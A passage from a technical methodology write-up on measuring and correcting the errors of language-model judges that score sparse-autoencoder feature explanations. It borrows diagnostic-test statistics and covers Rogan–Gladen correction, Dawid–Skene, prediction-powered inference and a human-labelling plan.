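| Incorporation | – | 1.4 (0.7–2.8) |
| Readers not blinded | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) | 1.1 (0.8–1.6) |
| Patients not consecutive | – | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) |
| Data collected retrospectively | – | 1.6 (1.1–2.2) |

A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80 percent has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16. Tripling that ratio is equivalent to raising both figures to 87 percent, and multiplying it by 4.9 is equivalent to raising them to 90 percent. The 4.9 figure comes from only five studies, and their results differed. The overestimate was severe for a test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire on alcohol abuse.

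Partial verification can be harmful despite its small figure. In the example with 10,000 passages, using only the checked passages raises the sensitivity from 75 to 97 percent but leaves the odds ratio at 193, because the two errors cancel exactly in that ratio.

The case against incorporation rests mostly on logic, because there is little evidence about its effect. *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy* (2004), a systematic review, found no evidence on the size of the effect, and the later estimate of 1.4 is compatible with no effect. Both surveys also compared different studies, so an effect attributed to one fault may come from something else that the studies with that fault had in common. We can't apply these figures to explanation scores, but they suggest fixing the choice of passages first.

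Kohn and colleagues add that a flawed study can still be informative if we know the direction of its bias. If a test does badly even at telling patients from healthy volunteers, it will do worse in a clinic. Likewise, if a judge given an explanation can't tell a feature's strongest passages from random text, either the explanation is bad or the judge can't use it.

### Readers who rarely see a target

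People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained a target, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found that radiologists missed a larger share of breast cancers when cancers were rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, keeping cancers at about 1 percent of cases. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one session. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in normal work and 12 percent in the session. False alarms rose from 20 percent in normal work to 27 percent in the session,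 though that difference could be chance. The radiologists also knew that the session was an experiment, so prevalence was not the only difference between the settings.

The usual explanation for the low-prevalence effect is that people become more reluctant to call an unclear case a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of targets in cancer screening and baggage checks at well below 1 percent. Many SAE features are similarly rare, so someone who labels a thousand random passages for a rare concept will probably miss some of the passages that contain it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect stubborn, so it is safer to give labelers a mix with plenty of positives and reweight the results afterwards than to ask them to concentrate.

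Research on explanation scores hasn't established whether language model judges shift in this way. Karvonen and colleagues and van der Ben and colleagues kept the mix of firing and silent passages fixed, and Chen changed it along with other things. A judge usually has no memory of earlier calls, so it can't build up an expectation over months as a radiologist does. But its instructions or the other passages in the prompt can still create one.

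The shift could also go in the opposite direction. The passage about the rent is the best candidate for a deadline among 13 random passages, so a judge that rarely answers "None" may choose it, but it looks weak beside seven passages with explicit due dates. To test this, a researcher could place the same borderline passages in prompts with one, four or seven clear positives and compare how often the judge says yes to the borderline ones. Showing the judge one passage per call would remove the influence of the other passages but would cost more.

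### QUADAS-2 and STARD 2015

Medical researchers turned these lessons into two checklists. One of them, QUADAS-2, is for people who review accuracy studies. *The Quality assessment of diagnostic accuracy studies* (Wright et al., 2015) reprints the form, which covers the selection of patients, the index test, the reference standard, and the flow of patients through the study. Most of its questions are easy to adapt to studies of language model judges.

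| Question for a medical study | Question for a judge validation study |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers enrol a consecutive or random sample and avoid a case–control design? | Do the passages represent ordinary text, or only its extremes? |
| Did they avoid inappropriate exclusions? | Did they keep weak firings and ambiguous passages? |
| Did they interpret the index test without knowing the reference result? | Could the judge infer the answer from marks, order or position? |
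| Did they set any threshold in advance? | Did they fix the prompt and the activation threshold before seeing results? |
| Is the reference standard likely to be right, and did its readers work blind? | Did careful people label the passages without seeing activations or the judge's answers? |
| Did all patients get the same reference standard? | Did the same people label the judge's yeses and noes? |

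*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items to report in a study of diagnostic accuracy. Papers on explanation scores rarely report several of them: the full table of index results against reference results, confidence intervals, the reason for the sample size, and the handling of missing or indeterminate results. Two more items are the range of severity among people with the disease, which corresponds to activation strength, and the other diagnoses among people without it, which correspond to near misses.

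Checklists have had a limited effect. The first STARD list, from 2003, raised the number of items that papers reported by 1.4 on average. In *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases*, only 120 of 308 rated studies had a low risk of bias in every part of the rating form. That form's successor, QUADAS-3, appeared in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers now begin by defining an ideal study to compare the real one with, and they rate each accuracy estimate separately.

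### A design for validating a judge

The ideal study of a judge would have careful readers label every passage in a long stretch of ordinary text for a random selection of explanations. Rare features make that unaffordable, but a researcher can get close to it by sampling:

1. Fix the judge, its prompt and the activation threshold. Draw features at random within bands of firing rate, whatever their scores, and use the explanations that an explainer actually wrote.
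2. Run the model on a continuous block of text that neither the explainer nor the SAE has seen, and record every activation.
3. For each feature, draw passages from every tenth of its activation range, from near misses and from the remaining silent text. Record each passage's chance of selection, so that the results can be reweighted.
4. Have at least two people label each passage independently, with only the explanation and the text in front of them. Let them answer "unclear", and keep those passages in the results as a separate category.
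5. Give the judge the same passages in prompts with the usual number and mix, then again with a different mix.
6. Publish the counts of the judge's answers against the readers' labels, with sensitivity and specificity for each band of firing rate and each level of activation.

A study with 100 features, 40 passages per feature and two readers needs 8,000 labels, which takes about 44 hours at 20 seconds per label. The confidence intervals should treat the 100 features, not the 4,000 passages, as the sample, because one oddly worded explanation can cause errors on all 40 of its passages.

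Grouping features by firing rate matters because a false-alarm rate that is harmless for a common feature can produce more false alarms than correct detections for a rare one. To measure that rate precisely, the researcher could run the judge on many thousands more passages where the feature doesn't fire, then have the readers check every passage the judge marked yes and a random sample of those it marked no. The readers would see these passages mixed together, without the judge's answers. Whether a passage is checked would then depend only on the judge's answer, as the correction by Begg and Greenes requires.

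Comparing the readers' labels with the activations would also measure the explanation's error separately from the judge's.

### Where the analogy fails

Doctors often can't give everyone the reference standard, because it is expensive or dangerous. Measuring a feature's activation takes little compute and gives an exact value for every passage. Researchers choose the threshold for firing, but once they set it, they know exactly which passages pass. Studies of whether a feature fires can therefore avoid partial verification and imperfect references.

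Whether a passage fits the explanation is a matter of judgement, with no equivalent of a biopsy to settle it. Two careful readers could disagree about whether "the rent is due before the end of the month" contains a date without either being wrong. Medicine has similar cases, such as the heart failure study, where the reference standard was the agreed opinion of two cardiologists. A panel of readers can also provide a reference standard for explanations, but where its members often disagree, a judge's apparent errors partly reflect the vagueness of the explanation.

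A medical study usually evaluates one test for one disease. For a language model judge, each explanation defines a new condition to detect, so a judge that recognises the names of rivers almost perfectly may still do badly with "formal tone". A validation study can estimate a judge's average error over explanations like those in its sample, but 40 passages per feature are too few to estimate its error on any particular explanation reliably.

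## Correcting scores for the judge's own errors

Once careful readers have measured how often a judge errs, a researcher can estimate the score it would have given without those errors. Epidemiologists faced the same problem when estimating how common a disease was with only an imperfect screening test.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published the standard solution in 1978. Suppose a share $c$ of a group has the disease. The test is positive for a share Se of those people and, wrongly, for a share 1 − Sp of the others. The share of positive results, $T$, is therefore

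$$T = \text{Se}\,c + (1-\text{Sp})(1-c), \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{T+\text{Sp}-1}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}$$

In a detection test, a passage has the "disease" if it fits the explanation. Se and Sp compare the judge with careful readers of the explanation, not with the feature's activations. The researcher applies the formula twice, once to passages on which the feature fires and once to passages on which it is silent. The first $c$ is the explanation's recall, and the second is the share of silent passages that the explanation wrongly covers. Reweighting these two shares to match the feature's firing rate, as with balanced samples earlier, gives the explanation's precision.

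A feature might fire on 0.1 percent of passages, and its judge might have a sensitivity of 0.85. If the judge answers yes for 80 percent of the firing passages and 8 percent of the silent ones, the balanced accuracy is 0.86.

| | Uncorrected | Sp = 0.95 | Sp = 0.92 | Sp = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Share of silent passages covered | 0.08 | 0.0375 | 0 | −0.013 |
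| Precision | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | no valid value |

Corrected precision depends almost entirely on the value used for the judge's specificity, while corrected recall hardly depends on it. If the judge wrongly says yes to 5 percent of passages that don't fit the explanation, the explanation's precision is terrible, but at 8 percent it is perfect. At 9 percent the formula gives a negative share, which people usually replace with zero.

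To show that precision is at least one half, the researcher would have to establish that the explanation covers less than about 0.09 percent of the silent passages. That requires knowing the judge's false-alarm rate to within about 0.07 percentage points. If the rate is 8 percent, estimating it that precisely takes more than half a million passages that readers have confirmed don't fit the explanation.

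Choosing better negatives takes far less work. In the earlier example of an explanation ten times too broad, a million passages contained 1,000 firings and 20,000 near misses, and the explanation wrongly covered 9,000 of the near misses, or 45 percent. A judge with Se = 0.85 and Sp = 0.95 would mark 41 percent of the near misses as covered. A researcher who wrongly believed that Sp was 0.92 would estimate the covered share at 43 percent and the precision at 0.104, close to the true 0.100. The same mistake moved the estimated precision from 0.02 to 1 before, but it has little effect here because most of the passages the judge marks as covered really are. The other 979,000 silent passages still need a separate check.

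### Errors that depend on the passage

The correction assumes that, among passages that fit the explanation, the judge errs at the same rate on firing and silent ones, and that the same holds among passages that don't fit. This assumption can fail when weak firings contain borderline examples of the concept, or when silent passages are chosen as near misses, which are harder to reject than random ones. A mark in a fuzzing passage can also give away the answer.

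A judge that reads an explanation in the explainer's narrow sense is the worst case, because its mistakes flatter the explanation. Say the explanation is "dates", the feature fires only on deadlines, and the judge accepts due dates but often rejects birthdays. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derived the size of the resulting bias. If the researcher measured $\text{Se}_0$ and $\text{Sp}_0$ on one set of passages, and the true rates in the group being tested are $\text{Se}^*$ and $\text{Sp}^*$, the corrected share is off by

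$$\frac{c\,(\text{Se}^*-\text{Se}_0)+(1-c)(\text{Sp}_0-\text{Sp}^*)}{\text{Se}_0+\text{Sp}_0-1}$$

Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.85 overall but only 0.40 for dates in near misses. Correcting with the overall figure gives 0.20 instead of 0.45 for the share of near misses covered, and the estimated precision doubles to 0.20.

Ameur and colleagues studied judges that grade AI agents on whether they completed a task. They cite an analysis of three such judges whose sensitivity was between 0.84 and 0.88 on the shortest third of the agents' records and between 0.18 and 0.48 on the longest third. In their own partly simulated test, they corrected the scores of four agents using the same sensitivity and specificity for all of them. The corrected scores were off by as much as 0.245, and none of 250 attempts ranked all four agents correctly. Asking the judge several times and taking the majority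 answer doesn't generally help, because it also makes the judge more likely to be wrong in cases it usually gets wrong.

The same problem affects comparisons between dictionaries. A judge probably makes fewer mistakes on single-word features than on features that depend on context, so one pair of error rates won't suit two dictionaries with different proportions of each. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the effect of sharing error rates when comparing language models that answer exam questions. On biology questions, one judge had a Youden index (Se + Sp − 1) of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using one model's error rates to correct both scores favoured the wrong model with high confidence. In simulations where the judge's error rates differed enough between models, the corrected difference in scores was further from the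 truth than the uncorrected one. Fiedler recommends reporting the Youden index for each model and the difference between them before trusting any correction.

### Intervals and the number of labels

The correction also makes a score less certain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance, which adds the uncertainty in the judge's yes-rate to the uncertainty in its measured error rates:

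$$\text{Var}(\hat c) \approx \frac{\dfrac{T(1-T)}{n}+(1-c)^2\,\dfrac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0}+c^2\,\dfrac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}}{(\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of passages judged, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of labelled passages that do and don't fit. With 100 of each and the figures from the worked case (Sp = 0.95), recall is 0.94, with a 95 percent interval from 0.81 to 1. The interval for the share of silent passages covered runs from 0 to 0.12, so precision could be anywhere from 0.008 to 1. Lee and colleagues add slight adjustments for small samples. In their simulations, with 200 labels and a judge whose sensitivity was 0.9 and specificity 0.7, the adjusted 95 percent intervals contained the truth about 95 percent of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained it, except near the few values where the judge's two kinds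 of error cancel.

Poor judges are hard to correct for because the variance of the corrected score has the squared Youden index in its denominator. An index of 0.8 raises the standard error by a quarter, and an index of 0.2 multiplies it by five.

How to divide the labels depends on what they are for. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the best ratio:

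$$m_1 : m_0 = c\sqrt{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})} \;:\; (1-c)\sqrt{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}$$

In the worked example, the recall estimate needs about 25 labelled passages that fit the explanation for every one that doesn't, while the estimate for silent passages needs 16 that don't fit for every one that does. Splitting the labels evenly wastes nearly half of them for either estimate.

Often the readers should skip the judge and label the test passages themselves. By Choi and colleagues' formula, calibrating the judge in the worked case takes about three times as many human labels as measuring recall directly with the same accuracy, and about twice as many for the silent passages. This comparison assumes that the judge's answers are free and unlimited. When Choi and colleagues had eight language models check one another's answers on a text benchmark, calibration saved human labels in only 6 of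 56 pairings, and in none on a benchmark with images. Calibrating one judge with 84 percent accuracy took four times as many labels as direct checking, because the judge accepted too many wrong answers.

Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of seven judges beat human-only evaluation on comparisons of chatbot answers, though one did on an easier benchmark. Calibration makes more sense when the same set of labels can be used for a thousand explanations. But this requires the judge's error rates to be similar across explanations, which is the assumption most likely to fail.

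Partial verification is also a risk when correcting a judge's scores. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a check in which people read 100 cases where a judge had given a model's description of a feature a score of zero. They attributed 11 percent of the zeros to judge error and 43.5 percent to poor reference labels. Zeros are therefore often undeserved, but this check can't be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity or specificity, because nobody read a matching sample of the descriptions that scored well.

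### Error rates without a reference

Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that could avoid the need for human labels. It estimates each judge's error rates from several judges' answers to the same items. The idea is that if judges make errors independently, they can agree more often than chance only because their answers all depend on the truth, and the judge that agrees most with the others must be the most accurate.

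For judges who say whether passages fit an explanation, the procedure is:

1. Start with a guess at each passage's true label, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and compute each judge's sensitivity and specificity, along with the share $c$ of passages that fit.
3. Use those figures to recompute the probability that each passage fits, giving more weight to accurate judges.
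4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

If judge $j$'s answer is $J_j$ (1 for yes, 0 for no), step 3 compares two products:

$$\frac{P(\text{fits}\mid J)}{P(\text{doesn't fit}\mid J)} = \frac{c}{1-c}\prod_j \frac{\text{Se}_j^{J_j}(1-\text{Se}_j)^{1-J_j}}{(1-\text{Sp}_j)^{J_j}\,\text{Sp}_j^{1-J_j}}$$

Three judges are enough to estimate $c$ and each judge's Youden index $D$, provided each judge does better than chance. Ameur and colleagues show this using the covariances between judges' answers. Under independence, the covariance of judges $j$ and $k$ is $c(1-c)D_jD_k$. The three pairs of judges give three equations, and a fourth comes from how all three answers vary together. That is enough equations for the four unknowns, while two judges would give too few for their three.

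Multiplying the probabilities in step 3 is valid only if the judges' errors are independent. If some judges share errors, the method can overestimate their accuracy and underestimate that of an independent judge. For example, if three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and half the passages fit, each pair should have a covariance of 0.09 with independent errors. If the first two share enough mistakes to raise their covariance to 0.15, an error correlation of about 0.4, solving the equations gives an accuracy of 89 percent for each of them and 73 percent for the third.

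Correlations of this size are ordinary. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families label sentence pairs that 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The usual formula for the number of independent votes that $k$ correlated ones are worth is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation. For Kohli's panel this gives 2.2. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Majority voting fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of what independent voting would have achieved, and the Dawid–Skene method and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11 percent of the gap.

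Using better models as judges doesn't make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.56 among three frontier models from different companies, compared with 0.20 among five small open models. The frontier models made far fewer errors, but they tended to make the same ones. Adding the small models to a frontier panel gave more independent evidence, but didn't always make the majority vote more accurate.

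Researchers can extend the method to allow for dependence, but they then need to know how strong it is. Ameur and colleagues point out that researchers can't work this out from the three judges' answers, so a limit on its strength has to come from human labels or another outside source. In their simulation, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.009 to 0.034 as dependence grew. An estimate that used human labels on a random tenth of the items stayed below 0.01.

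### Prediction-powered inference

The estimate that held up comes from a family of methods that don't model the judge's errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the best-known one, prediction-powered inference (PPI), in 2023. The judge answers yes or no for every passage, and readers label a small random sample of the passages. The average difference between the judge's answers and the readers' labels on that sample is then used to correct the judge's overall yes-rate.

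For example, a judge says yes to 41 percent of 2,000 near misses. Readers label 200 others drawn at random from the same source and find that 92 fit (46 percent), while the judge says yes to 84 of the same 200 (42 percent). The judge undercounts by four points, so the corrected share is 45 percent. In symbols,

$$\hat c = \bar Y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\left(\bar J_{\text{all}}-\bar J_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

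where $\bar Y$ is the readers' yes-rate, $\bar J$ is the judge's on the large or the labelled set, and $\lambda = 1$. A refinement called PPI++ chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. With a useless judge, $\lambda$ goes to zero and the readers' labels stand alone.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) give variance formulas for all of these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. The table applies these formulas to 200 labels and 2,000 further judged passages, for the judge with Se = 0.85 and Sp = 0.95.

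| Method | Standard error, near misses (45% fit) | Standard error, random silent passages (0.9% fit) |
|---|---|---|
| Readers alone | 0.035 | 0.007 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| PPI | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| PPI++ | 0.022 | 0.006 |

The judge helps on near misses, where PPI with 200 reader labels gives as precise an estimate as about 420 reader labels would alone. On random silent passages, plain PPI does worse than ignoring the judge, because the judge's false alarms outnumber the passages that fit, and even PPI++ gains almost nothing.

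Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is never less precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. On real comparisons between chatbots, with 41 to 49 human labels each, 90 percent intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen, because it still works when the share of fits differs between the labelled passages and the passages being scored. This matters because the share can differ greatly between features, and the judge's error changes with it. The judge in the example undercounts by four points when 45 percent of near misses fit, but overcounts by four points for a feature whose explanation fits only 5 percent of its near misses. Applying the first feature's PPI correction to the second would turn a yes-rate of 9 percent into an estimate of 13 percent, when the true share is 5 percent.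 So a PPI correction estimated on one feature can't be applied to another. PPI can correct an average over many features, provided the labelled features are a random sample of them.

PPI requires random selection and good labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) constructs an example with a judge that rewards length. The judge's scores show no difference between ordinary answers and a shorter, plainer style, but the correction works without anyone removing the bias, because the labelled sample reveals it. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with judges whose errors had a correlation of 0.82. The method's intervals remained valid, and bad judges only make them wider.

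Selection can be random without being even. If the program picks passage $i$ for labelling with a known probability $\varphi_i$, each correction counts $1/\varphi_i$ times:

$$\hat c = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m_i+\frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}\,(Y_i-\hat m_i)\right]$$

Here $\hat m_i$ is the predicted chance that passage $i$ fits, given the judge's answer and anything else known about the passage. $R_i$ is 1 if readers labelled the passage and 0 otherwise, and $Y_i$ is their label. Ameur and colleagues recommend this estimator as the default whenever there is a budget for human labels. It was off by less than 0.003 in the four-agent test where the Rogan–Gladen correction was off by up to 0.245. It works best when readers label a larger share of the passages whose labels are hard to predict.

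When labels are very scarce, a researcher can add assumptions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range, which reduces the variance but adds a small bias.

### Getting more from each human label

All of this depends on human labels, so cheaper labels help. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) worked on reducing the cost for neurons in image models. They wanted to measure the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept in its explanation across all 50,000 images in a dataset, but paying three crowd workers to label every image would cost about $600 per explanation.

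Their first saving came from importance sampling, a way of choosing inputs unevenly and then weighting them to undo the choice. An image affects the correlation most when the neuron's activation and the concept's presence are both far from average. Nobody knows in advance where the concept is present, so the researchers used rough guesses from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. With $\bar a_i$ for the standardised activation and $\bar c_i$ for the standardised guess, they picked image $i$ with probability

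$$q_i \propto |\bar a_i\,\bar c_i+\epsilon|$$

where the small constant $\epsilon$ is meant to give every image some chance. Each label then counts in proportion to $1/q_i$. This reached the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about one thirtieth of the labels. Sampling by activation alone did less well but was still much better than uniform sampling.

The second saving came from how they combined workers' answers. The workers were wrong about 13 percent of the time, which is disastrous for rare concepts. If 1 percent of images contain the concept and two workers both say yes, Bayes' rule gives odds of

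$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\left(\frac{0.87}{0.13}\right)^2 = 0.45$$

which is a probability of only 31 percent. A majority vote would have counted the concept as present. With SigLIP's guess as the starting probability in place of a flat 1 percent, the researchers needed about a fifth as many ratings. The same arithmetic favours near misses. If half of them fit, two yeses give a probability of 98 percent.

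Together, the savings cut the cost to 72 cents per explanation, for 90 images with two raters each, or 720 dollars for 1,000 explanations. Oikarinen and colleagues expected the estimated correlation to be off by 12 to 16 percent of its value. The 12 percent figure relies on SigLIP's guesses, so the human evaluation again depends partly on an automated judge. In one of the two models, those guesses raised the best method's average correlation from 0.15 to 0.24. That method had also used SigLIP to write its explanations, but it still came first when the researchers left SigLIP out of the ratings.

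Nobody has yet measured these savings on text features. A cheap judge's answers could replace SigLIP's, but workers take longer to read a passage than to look at an image, and their errors on a concept such as "formal tone" are unlikely to be as random as the method assumes.

### A plan for scoring 1,000 features

A study of modest size can combine these methods. It would estimate the average recall and precision of a dictionary's explanations, with valid confidence intervals, and reliably check the few features that someone plans to use.

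1. **Judge every feature.** Draw 1,000 features at random within bands of firing rate. For each, give the judge 100 firing passages from the whole activation range, 100 near misses and 100 other silent passages. At the prices Paulo and colleagues estimated for detection, these 300,000 answers cost about 18 dollars.
2. **Run the controls.** Repeat the scoring with shuffled explanations and with features from a randomised network or dictionary, and publish the best explanation-free rule beside the score, as Chen recommends. If the real explanations don't clearly beat all of these, there is little point in correcting anything.
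3. **Label a reference sample.** Follow the 8,000-label validation design described earlier, with two readers, 100 random features, and 20 firing passages and 20 near misses per feature.
4. **Screen the remaining text.** Across all 1,000 features, the judge has seen 100,000 other silent passages. Readers label every one it accepted and 1,000 random ones it rejected, in mixed order.
5. **Correct the averages.** Use PPI for the firing passages and near misses, and the weighted counts for the rest.

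The judge should answer in the same format when its error rates are measured and when it scores explanations, because error rates measured with a list of passages, as in SAEBench, may not hold when passages are shown one at a time.

In this invented example, all 1,000 features are in the band that fires on 0.1 percent of passages, to keep the numbers simple.

| Passages | Number per million | Judge's yes-rate | Corrected share that fits | Passages covered |
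|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 860 |
| Near misses | 20,000 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 6,000 |
| Other silent | 979,000 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 1,958 |

Average recall is 0.86. The 95 percent interval is about 0.83 to 0.89 if the standard deviation across features is 0.15 for the gap between judge and readers and 0.25 for the judge's yes-rate. Readers working without the judge on the same 100 features would get an interval about 1.5 times as wide.

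Precision is 860 out of 8,818, or 0.10. The last row comes from the screening, where the judge accepted 500 passages and the readers agreed with 200. The readers found no fits among the 1,000 rejected passages, but the true rate could still be up to 0.3 percent, which would add about 2,900 covered passages and lower the precision to 0.07. Screening works here because the study pools 1,000 features; it would not work for one feature with 100 such passages. However, a few very broad explanations can dominate the pooled figure, so the report should also show how the near-miss shares vary between features.

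The two labelling steps take 11,000 labels, or about 61 hours at 20 seconds each. The readers should fix the number of labels in advance. When Ameur and colleagues recomputed ordinary 95 percent intervals after every new item, only 54 percent of runs had intervals that all contained the true value. Someone who wants to stop early needs wider intervals designed for repeated checking.

None of this corrects the score of any single feature. For a shortlist of 20 features, two readers could label 90 passages per feature, which takes another 20 hours. If the feature fires on half of its passages, a recall of 0.86 has an interval of about ±0.10. The readers should use newly drawn passages, because a feature may have made the shortlist through a lucky draw of the earlier ones.

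A paper based on this plan should report:

- the judge's version and prompt, the number of passages per prompt, and how the researchers chose each group of passages
- the judge's uncorrected yes-rate in each group, with the results of the controls beside it
- the counts from the reference sample and the screening for each group of passages, with the readers' agreement with each other
- corrected recall and precision for each band of firing rate, with intervals and with any estimates that fell outside 0 to 1 before truncation

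Comparing two dictionaries requires a reference sample from each. If the judge's Youden index differs clearly between the two samples, the uncorrected scores can't show which dictionary has the better explanations.
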